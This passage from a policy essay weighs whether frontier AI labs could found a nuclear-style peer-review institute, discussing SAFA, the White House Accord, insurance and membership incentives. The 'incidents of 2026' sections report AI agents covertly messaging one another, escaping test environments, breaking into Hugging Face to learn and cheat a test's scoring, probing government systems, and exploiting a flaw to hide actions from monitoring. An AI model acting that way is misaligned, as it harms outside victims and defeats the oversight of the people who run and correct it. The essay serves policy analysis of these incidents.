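Most of the detail on SAFA dates from 24 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, define how the labs' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, and set qualifications for the independent auditors who evaluate models and labs. It would also support outside organisations that test models before release.

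The work on commitments could be especially useful for peer review. If a lab has promised to test its models thoroughly before releasing them, a reviewer cannot judge whether it has kept the promise until someone specifies which tests it should run, how long before release it should run them, and what it should do about a bad result. INPO's performance objectives and criteria specify such details for nuclear plants. If SAFA specified them for AI, it would write part of the standard that a review team needs.

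The plan for auditors is also promising, because they would examine labs as well as models. But they would be outsiders rather than peers from other labs. The published accounts do not mention grades or regular return visits, and Stan notes that the labs have not set out enforcement powers. The working group had not yet decided whether SAFA should run its own tests alongside CAISI.

The group's candidates for chief executive reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the venture capitalist David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's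 foundation.

The secondhand accounts disagree about how far the search had gone. ETV Bharat wrote that the labs had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 reported that the group had not formally contacted everyone on its list and that some might no longer be under consideration. The names are therefore better evidence of the kind of leader the labs want than of who will lead SAFA. The labs seem to want people with standing in both parties, which would make sense if they hope to bring the government back in. Barnes and Christiano have more direct experience evaluating AI systems, but Christiano's position at OpenAI's foundation would give him a conflict of interest whenever SAFA dealt with OpenAI.

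SAFA's scope and membership rules were also unsettled. 李 reported that the group did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models. They might come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA would choose. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers in particular would have little say in the standards. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution simply to answer public concern.

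By early December 2026, none of the three labs appeared to have announced SAFA's launch. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was asking for legislation. In an essay on 30 November, he called for government-approved testing and third-party audits that could block an unsafe system (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). So at least one of SAFA's planners does not consider an industry body sufficient.

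President Trump and six technology companies had also signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, and an independent external audit. The signatories are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now runs Elon Musk's AI business. Several of them are missing from the plans for SAFA. But under the Accord each company checks its own controls and hires its own auditor, and no company examines a competitor.

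The Accord's timetable could make SAFA's job harder. At a White House meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. If SAFA starts work early in 2027, its founders will have chosen their auditors before it sets the qualifications for auditors, and it might then have to tell them that their choices don't qualify.

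### Three ways to start

Expanding the Forum would give a peer-review institute the widest initial membership, because the Forum includes Meta as well as the three labs behind SAFA. Its members have also agreed on a way to exchange sensitive information. Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO" that lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. A body that writes binding rules would need all three, but peer review could begin without them, as it did at INPO. The Forum would first need reviewers, criteria and the attention of chief executives. Thomas suggests that labs lend research and safety staff to committees that write audit rules. Similar committees could turn the Forum's technical reports into criteria for reviewers.

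The Forum's members joined an organisation that publishes guidance and supports research. For peer review, they would have to let rivals into their offices and pay many times more. Meta, which had a seat on the Forum's board at the time of the last annual report, might well refuse, given Zuckerberg's views. The Forum would also have to rethink its requirement that new members have a record of safety, which makes sense for a group that promotes good practice but could exclude the developer most in need of a review. INPO, by contrast, lets companies remain members when their plants earn poor grades. Three of the Forum's four founders are planning a new body, which suggests that they do not see the Forum as the natural home for closer oversight.

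Peer review could be built into SAFA while its design is still open. Three leading labs want to launch it, and Altman and Hassabis have publicly supported common standards. A review programme would need incident reports and precise commitments anyway, so adding visits to SAFA's planned work should cost less than creating another organisation to conduct them.

With only three companies, however, a team visiting OpenAI could borrow reviewers only from Google and Anthropic, two of its closest competitors. When INPO reviews a member, it can draw on 21 others. OpenAI would have good reason to worry about what the visitors might learn, and its chief executive might dismiss a harsh report as the work of rivals. Outside experts could fill some places on the team, but they would know less about how a frontier lab works day to day.

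SAFA would also write standards and might one day enforce them, which could make employees less frank with its review teams. The risk may be small at first, while SAFA has no clear powers, but it would grow if the labs obtained the federal backing that some of them want. INPO offers a partial precedent for managing this risk. Its only task tied directly to regulation is the accreditation of training, which it leaves to a separate board. SAFA could similarly keep its visit reports away from the staff who write rules and certify auditors. Employees would still have to trust the separation, which might take years of visits without a leak.

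A separate institute would avoid this conflict. The nuclear industry did this in 1979, when four existing associations announced a new institute instead of giving the job to one of themselves. An AI institute could promise from the start never to punish anyone. That might make it more acceptable to Zuckerberg, since a purely advisory body would leave each company responsible for its own products. The institute might also appeal to Musk, who has already proposed that rivals test one another's models.

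But none of the labs is known to be planning such an institute. It would need its own money and staff while the labs are hiring auditors under the Accord and preparing to launch SAFA, and these efforts would compete for the same few experts. The doubts of the person who had worked with the Forum would apply here too. Companies that belonged to three safety organisations might look responsible to the public even if none of the three had examined them closely.

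SAFA seems the most likely host in the near future because three leading labs intend to launch it and have not finished designing it. Two or three labs could try out the method before choosing a host, by agreeing to review how the others isolate and monitor their models during dangerous tests, which is where OpenAI's precautions failed before the Hugging Face attack. They would need a new confidentiality agreement, because reviewers would see much more than the Forum's agreement covers. The labs could then find out whether reviewers from a rival notice problems that a company's own staff have missed, before spending INPO-sized sums on an organisation to employ them.

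## Whether such a body can be founded without a disaster

Even a small trial of mutual review would require a company to show its rivals where its safety practice is weak. The main reason to doubt that frontier developers will agree is that other industries seem to have done so only after a catastrophe. American utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island. Chemical makers launched Responsible Care, their shared safety programme, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Until a disaster happens, each firm knows that inspection will take staff time and expose secrets, and may produce an embarrassing report. In return, inspection lowers the chance of an accident that may never happen, and that would probably happen to another firm.

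The nuclear industry's earlier history strengthens the objection. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency cooling, as would happen at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers who studied the event saw the danger, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The industry could have learned much of the technical lesson from Davis-Besse, yet it founded no institute until a similar failure melted a reactor core.

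An accident like Three Mile Island persuades doubters that the danger is real, makes every firm suffer for one firm's failure, convinces firms that government will act if they don't, and gives them a detailed case to study. None of these effects strictly requires a catastrophe, so a series of smaller incidents might produce some of them.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented incident is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, began leaving one another messages on an internal server during training. They were supposed to be working in isolation. One team at OpenAI noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of that server in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. They had the server rebuilt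 and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

OpenAI let two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to a shorter post under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents most often joined to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

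OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told there was no connection. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, reported a case from its own work in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after being deliberately given internet access.

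*AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly summary by the London law firm Fladgate, reports that by the end of September Google and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped from test environments. Some of the escaped models at the four companies reached live systems, but Fladgate does not specify whether Google's or Meta's did.

Other incidents involved governments. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Two days later OpenAI said it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, said the agents did not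 appear to have disclosed any non-public information. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of these accounts mentions an injury or lasting damage to an essential service.

### What the companies changed

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered the tests involved. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

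These changes did not prevent another failure. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. Fladgate describes an incident on that date, presumably the same one, in which an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met the company's safety standards in internal tests.

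Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It acknowledged relying largely on a single layer of defence, and added software that blocks a model's attempt to escape and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that an environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the model while it works. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but mostly in the spring, so it cannot count this as a response to the incidents. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of the company's next model.

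Google's and Meta's responses are harder to assess, because Fladgate records their containment failures without describing any changes that followed.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this progress. In October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses they had found at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). INPO would normally verify such fixes itself.

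### How far the incidents do the work of an accident

The incidents have made the danger more real to most of the leading labs, but the people who changed their behaviour most were mainly those who had already worried about AI. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September call to slow development. But President Trump told the United Nations that the safety warnings were a "hoax", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed talk of existential risk as unscientific. Mark Zuckerberg still thought that labs' own incentives were strong enough to keep them to a safe pace.

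The incidents have supplied a shared case more successfully. Anthropic found its own three breaches because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it then used published details of the OpenAI attack to design simulations to test its models. INPO's reports on plant events are meant to have this effect, and here it happened without an institute. But the case is incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside review to events between 7 and 13 July. The agreed scope also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies work, which other labs would most need to know. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations, in which outsiders could rerun the models, interview staff and search the training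 data. Congress had given the Kemeny Commission the power to compel testimony, so its investigation did not depend on a utility's permission.

Legal pressure has grown since Victor wrote in September that government seemed unable to intervene credibly. Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In November, however, California sued OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. The suit cites the Hugging Face attack and alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards. Democrats also won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made federal safety legislation more likely. But no new law had followed by the beginning of December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article. Trump could also veto one. Labs now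 have more reason to expect regulation than they did in September, though probably less than the utilities had in 1979.

The largest gap is that one lab's failure has not clearly hurt the others. In mid-November, four months after the attack, Anthropic completed the biggest initial share offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Investors evidently did not think that OpenAI's failure, or Anthropic's own incidents, had ruined the industry. A lab that responds by slowing down may even help its competitors. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Bhardwaj's argument that the firms are hostages of one another so far describes only what a worse accident could do to them.

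The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, and the Kemeny Commission expected its radiation to have a negligible effect on public health. But it frightened the public and cast doubt on every utility's reactors. A more serious AI incident might therefore lead rival developers to cooperate even if it killed nobody, provided that customers, investors or governments held the whole industry responsible.

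### Whether the incidents were enough

Victor concluded in September that none of the incidents up to then was "probably enough to inspire a serious self-regulatory system". The opposite view is that they have already prompted a good deal of action, including the training pauses and the plan for SAFA. The law firm Holland & Knight writes that the industry experienced the July attack as a wake-up call.

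The dates weaken the claim that the incidents produced SAFA. Google and Hassabis had published their proposals before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the labs' discussions began before Amodei's September essay. The attack seems to have added urgency to an existing idea, as 李 also reports. This is some evidence against the argument that such a body needs a founding accident, because the labs had started working towards one without an accident, though they have yet to launch it.

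The pauses are real concessions, since the labs lose time in a close race. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue, whereas under peer review its competitors would help judge whether its precautions were adequate. The closest step toward peer review is a legally binding agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating, under which each would test the other's commercial models for weaknesses. Fladgate reports that they would use the same kind of remote connection as customers and promise not to keep each other's data. This could reveal faults in released products but, like Musk's proposal, would not show how a company runs its own tests.

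Other commitments made in the autumn also stop short of mutual inspection. In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign and that nobody has explained how the promises would be enforced. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed common capability limits until they can monitor their models better. He did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

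Victor's judgement therefore holds for peer review, though it understates the effect of the incidents. Because of them, labs have restrained themselves and discussed common standards, but no lab has yet agreed to let a rival's employees examine how it works.

### Bodies founded without a catastrophe

Victor's examples of industries that regulate themselves are finance, biotechnology and aviation. Their histories differ on whether a disaster has to come first.

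Aviation fits the objection closely. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The near miss had revealed the same danger, but it took the crash to prompt a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, which NASA began running in 1976.

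Finance also doesn't clearly show that such a body can be founded without a disaster. The 1938 law that led to FINRA's predecessor was one of the reforms that followed the 1929 stock market crash.

Biotechnology offers better precedents for cooperating on safety before a disaster. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments, and the following February scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety conditions for resuming them. They acted before any known accident, but they were mostly academic researchers, who had less to lose from a pause than companies in a commercial race. A closer parallel is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which competing makers of custom DNA founded in 2009. Its members agreed to screen orders for dangerous sequences and to vet their customers, although nobody was known to have used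 synthetic DNA in an attack. The US government was drafting guidance on screening at the time, which gave them another reason to act.

The threat of legislation can also be enough by itself. After Senate hearings on violent video games in December 1993, senators introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission. The industry set up its own Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, and Congress never passed the bill. Games had caused controversy but no disaster, yet a specific bill with sponsors gave competing companies a reason to cooperate.

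These cases show that rivals can found a common body before a disaster. They are weaker evidence that AI developers could found their own INPO, because the DNA makers agreed on how to screen orders and the games companies on how to label products. Neither arrangement centred on competitors visiting one another to judge how well each company was run. SAFA's planned work on guidelines, commitments and auditors is closer to what these industries accepted, so its founders may not need a catastrophe to launch it. A programme of confidential visits and grades would be more demanding, and founding one probably requires more pressure than the incidents of 2026 have created.

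Victor warns that delay could bring more companies to the frontier, in the United States, China and elsewhere, with new ideas and new risks. If developers wait for an accident before founding the institute, the accident might make them more willing to cooperate, but there could be more of them to bring together.

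## Who would have to join, and what would bring them in

Every company with a federal licence to build or run a commercial reactor belongs to INPO. Nobody licenses frontier AI developers, so the founders of a peer-review institute would have to decide which companies should belong. They could base membership on the computing power used in training, a model's measured abilities, the company's revenue or whether it sells in the United States, and each criterion would bring in a different set of companies.

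### Where to draw the line

Training compute is the easiest of these to apply early, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training a model. The July design in Lawfare set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. This would almost certainly include xAI, which has built some of the world's largest data centres, and probably Meta. Microsoft and Amazon would qualify through models they train themselves, but not by running OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for customers. By outside estimates, the models that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere had released by 2025 were below the threshold. Good engineering can also keep a strong model below the threshold. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published figures implying that its V3 model of December 2024 used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, yet V3 rivalled that year's leading American models.

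A capability threshold, which Hassabis and SAFA's planners favour, would cover an efficient developer like DeepSeek. It would also treat open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and alter, the same as other developers. But a company learns its model's score only after training, and things can go wrong before then, as when OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages during training. The founders would also have to choose between a fixed threshold and one that rises with the best models. With a fixed threshold, more companies would qualify every year as Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese laboratories reached the level of today's best models. A rising threshold would keep the institute small, but it would stop covering companies whose models were as dangerous as before.

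A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A revenue test would include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta because of their other businesses, but could miss a well-funded start-up that trained a powerful model before it had sold anything. Such a test is more useful for sparing small companies the expense. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 does this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations in training a model and also have annual revenue above $500 million.

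Requiring membership of every company that deploys models in the United States would cover the most companies, including Mistral, Cohere and any Chinese laboratory that offers its services to Americans. However, the requirement would not cover models still in testing, such as those OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It would also work badly for open-weight models. A Chinese laboratory can publish one without doing any business in America, and an American company can then download it and sell access. The requirement would then apply to the American company, which could tell reviewers little about how the laboratory had trained the model.

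Compute is probably the best first test for membership in a body that inspects companies, with a capability test to include efficient developers that fall below the compute threshold. Meta and xAI would be hard to leave out under either test.

### The likely holdouts

Meta seems the least willing to join. Responding to Amodei's September essay, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely (Chris Thomas, Reuters, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He argued that labs that neglect safety will fall behind, and that those whose models cause harm will face significant liability. Meta had delayed its Muse release to strengthen security, without asking other labs to wait.

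Zuckerberg objects less to inspection than to coordination. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wants more of them. Meta also signed the White House Accord, which includes an external audit. Meta could still refuse to admit reviewers from Google, but the dispute would then be about rivals and trade secrets, and an institute could offer terms to address those concerns.

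Zuckerberg's argument about incentives is weakest when the victims are not customers. Someone who distrusts an AI agent can switch to another, but Hugging Face had no such choice when OpenAI's agents broke in. Liability may also come too late to change behaviour. Chris Thomas notes that weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing.

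Elon Musk's position is harder to predict. His plan for rivals to test one another's models is closer to peer review than anything Zuckerberg has supported, but it involves no institution. He might gladly send testers to examine a competitor's model but refuse to let competitors grade how xAI operates.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang matters because most frontier developers buy his chips and the White House appears to listen to him. He has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*), and he thinks regulation would handicap American companies against Chinese ones. But Fladgate reports that he accepts that a lab should shut down rather than ship unsafe products if it cannot contain its experiments. Someone would have to judge whether a lab can do that, and a review team could, although Huang has not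 proposed one.

### Why a company gains by staying out

A company can want its rivals to undergo review and still prefer not to undergo it itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five developers has a 2 percent chance per year of causing an accident that would cost every one of the five $50 billion. Each developer's accidents would then cost each company an average of $1 billion a year. Suppose also that review halves a member's own chance of an accident and costs it $1 billion a year, mostly in delayed releases and staff time rather than membership dues.

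| What the company does | Yearly saving on accidents | Yearly cost of review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins alone | $0.5bn | $1bn | Loses $0.5bn |
| Joins along with the other four | $2.5bn | $1bn | Gains $1.5bn |
| Stays out while the other four join | $2bn | Nothing | Gains $2bn |

Joining costs a company $1 billion and saves it $0.5 billion, whatever the others do. Each company therefore does better by staying out, but if all five stay out, each misses the $1.5 billion it would gain if all joined. A penalty of more than $0.5 billion a year for staying out would make joining the better choice.

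A company would also gain by joining alone if review cost less than $0.5 billion. The example assumes that an accident hurts rivals as much as the company responsible, but investors' calm after the Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt this. If an accident cost each rival less than $12.5 billion, a quarter of what the responsible company lost, the five companies would lose money on review even if all of them joined. Review might still be worthwhile for the public, whose losses the example leaves out.

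### Insurance

An American nuclear utility that stays out of INPO cannot buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), according to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. NEIL also takes INPO's findings into account when it sets premiums. It is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so the other utilities help pay for a badly run plant's claims. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the paper.

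Insurance can make a company more careless because someone else will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by inspecting the company, charging more for bad practice or refusing coverage. Trout argues that insurance improves safety overall when companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer does enough to outweigh the moral hazard.

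Trout thinks frontier developers have reasons to take too little care, especially over catastrophes that harm people other than their customers. They are racing for market share. Safety research is expensive upfront, and rivals can benefit from the results without paying. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and the one who moves fastest may most underestimate the danger. An "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, which tempts each to rely on the others' caution. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seven months after the paper appeared.

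No insurer can correct this yet. Existing policies probably cover most small harms, such as false information or copyright violations, but Trout is almost certain that they exclude the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers also have almost no past losses to use in estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. After talking to some of them, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, and most to refuse much above $500 million. The largest developers can instead insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge it.

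Trout therefore proposes a law requiring a few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes. Insurance from captives (insurers the developers own) would not qualify. The developers could form a mutual like NEIL and lend it engineers. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would charge more. Because the insurer would have only a few policyholders and face enormous possible claims, it would need to find out which precautions work before accidents happened. Trout expects much less from a law requiring many companies to carry smaller amounts of insurance, because insurers would put less effort into each company and the largest developers would use captives.

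Even under the stricter law, a discount for members would probably be too small to bring in a holdout. At a 10 percent premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, so even free insurance would not match the $500 million penalty in the example. Refusing to insure nonmembers would be far more powerful. If the law required insurance and the mutual sold it only to institute members, as NEIL sells only to INPO members, a developer outside the institute could not operate legally.

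The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point out that insurers would struggle to price the risk at a particular AI company. Trout concedes this but replies that insurers can still require specific precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. A review institute could also help insurers judge a company's risk, as INPO does for NEIL.

The history of nuclear insurance gives a further reason for caution. Before Three Mile Island, the utilities had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, and since 1975 federal law had made them share the cost of one another's worst accidents. Neither arrangement led them to create a mutual or an effective system of self-regulation. Trout infers that mutuals handle this problem better than insurers owned by outside investors. But NEIL and INPO were both founded after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much of the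 later improvement came from the mutual and how much from the shock of the accident. NEIL also insures utilities mainly against their own losses, such as damage to a reactor, whereas Trout's proposed law would cover harm to other people.

### Contracts, customers and the law

Suppliers of computing power could make membership a condition of their contracts. This would put the most pressure on developers that rent most of their computing, such as Cohere. Meta and xAI, the two developers most likely to refuse to join, have large data centres of their own, so cloud companies have less influence over them. Both still need chips, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is unlikely to impose a condition whose purpose he opposes. Suppliers that agreed to cut off a company could also break antitrust law.

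According to Trout, developers can already hardly sell to large business customers without general liability and cyber insurance. If banks and hospitals also required membership of the institute, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere would have a strong reason to join. Meta would have less reason to, because it earns most of its money from advertising.

Making membership a condition of federal contracts could push Musk to join, since SpaceX, which now runs his AI business, depends heavily on them. The condition would affect Meta less and most Chinese laboratories not at all. President Trump, who calls the safety warnings a hoax, seems unlikely to impose it, and if a later president did, a successor could remove it.

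Congress could require membership, as it might for the supervised bodies that some writers propose. The White House Accord might become binding sooner; Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering this. A binding accord would require companies to accept audits, but not visits from rivals.

Courts could create a milder duty without a new law. In negligence cases, they generally compare a company's behaviour with the best practice in its industry, as Trout explains. Once most developers followed the institute's criteria, a holdout that caused an accident would struggle to justify not following them. Zuckerberg would find this hard to dismiss, since he already relies on liability to keep labs careful. However, companies can also limit their liability by keeping the industry's standards low.

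### What a poor grade should cost

These pressures could backfire if they penalized members with low grades as heavily as companies that stayed out. A badly run developer would then pay for the review and still be penalized. It would do better to leave, and the institute would lose the members that most needed it.

INPO avoids much of this problem by treating a weakness less severely than a failure to correct it. A utility whose plant gets a low grade remains a member and receives help, but INPO can be much harsher if the utility does not improve. Trout, drawing on Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, recounts that INPO once gave the NRC damaging information about a plant owner, which led to the dismissal of the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer.

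An AI institute could follow a similar order. After a first poor grade, the developer would agree on repairs and a date for another visit, and only the institute, the other chief executives and the insurer would know about the grade. If the developer had not improved by that visit, the insurer could make it bear more of any future loss or require particular precautions. Expulsion would come last, and it would have to be worse for the company than any earlier step. Otherwise the company might accept expulsion rather than make the repairs.

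Members would also have to commit to visits in advance, since even a company that supports outside testing may decline it for a particular model. Anthropic, which has called for evaluators with permanent access to AI labs, decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before release. Fladgate calls this a first for a major model.

### The reactor start-ups outside INPO

INPO itself now has to win over companies that were not around when it was founded. In April, Camacho reported on nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor. Only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which has support from both Sam Altman and Meta, hoped to join as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy would not commit to joining but did not rule it out. The other four either did not reply or did not say whether they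 would join.

INPO developed its methods around large conventional reactors, and Aalo's adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that adapting them to smaller ones needed careful thought. Before committing to INPO's framework, Aalo also wanted to know how the NRC would oversee such reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that the start-ups are trying to make money, and that newcomers who have not yet seen INPO make a plant more efficient are more likely to regard it as red tape.

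Many of the hesitant start-ups have only designs on paper, and the supplier programme involves less than an operator's full membership, so they have not yet refused to let INPO review a working plant. INPO also had confidentiality agreements with seven other companies and was in early contact with five more. The start-ups' willingness to join will face a harder test when they want to insure reactors they run themselves, because insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a plant and what to charge.

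An AI institute would meet similar doubts from any developer that arrived after others had written the criteria. Newcomers might also have reason to suspect its motives. Devanney, who criticises INPO as bloated and obsessed with paperwork, claims that the large utilities that control it are not inclined to welcome new competition. He offers no evidence, but a start-up might reasonably worry about this. INPO has responded by inviting newcomers onto a committee that advises it on supporting new kinds of plant.

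### Starting small or including everyone

Victor wants to begin with as few companies as possible, and the example suggests that a small group could work. Two members would break even, but three would each gain $0.5 billion a year. Three companies are also planning SAFA. In a group of three, each member would have a reason to stay, because if one left, the other two would have little reason to continue and the company that left would lose its benefit too. In a group of four or five, the others would still gain by continuing after one left, so the company that left could get most of the benefit without paying. A larger group would therefore need an outside penalty to hold together, but a small one might not.

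INPO was founded because the industry shares a reputation, and it argues for including everyone for the same reason. Place told Camacho that the whole industry was at risk "if the nuclear community doesn't come together in whole". In the example, reviewing three developers lowers the yearly chance of an accident from about 10 percent to 7, while reviewing all five lowers it to 5. The difference would be larger if the two outsiders were the most dangerous, as they might be if they had stayed out because they expected poor grades. Victor also thinks every large developer must eventually join.

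If the institute could start only once every developer had joined, Zuckerberg could block it by refusing. Three willing labs could start without him, provided that they planned from the start for others to join. They could invite Meta, xAI and an open-weight developer such as Mistral to help write the criteria before asking them to accept visits. Otherwise a company that joined later might find, as Aalo did, that the methods suited somebody else's technology. The founders would also need to press early for compulsory insurance or a legal duty to join, because without some penalty for staying out, the institute might never grow beyond its founders.

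## Whether AI safety practice is mature enough to be rated

A review team needs a written standard for judging a company's practice. In nuclear power, that standard draws on decades of running reactors. Frontier developers have much less experience running large groups of autonomous agents, and some of what they thought was good practice in spring 2026 had failed by that summer. An AI institute would have to work out which parts of the developers' work it could judge fairly.

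### What INPO's criteria rest on

INPO can draw on extensive experience shared by nuclear plants. American plants sent it more than 2,000 reports a year, typically within 50 days of an event, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). When one station found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, other stations inspected theirs before any failed.

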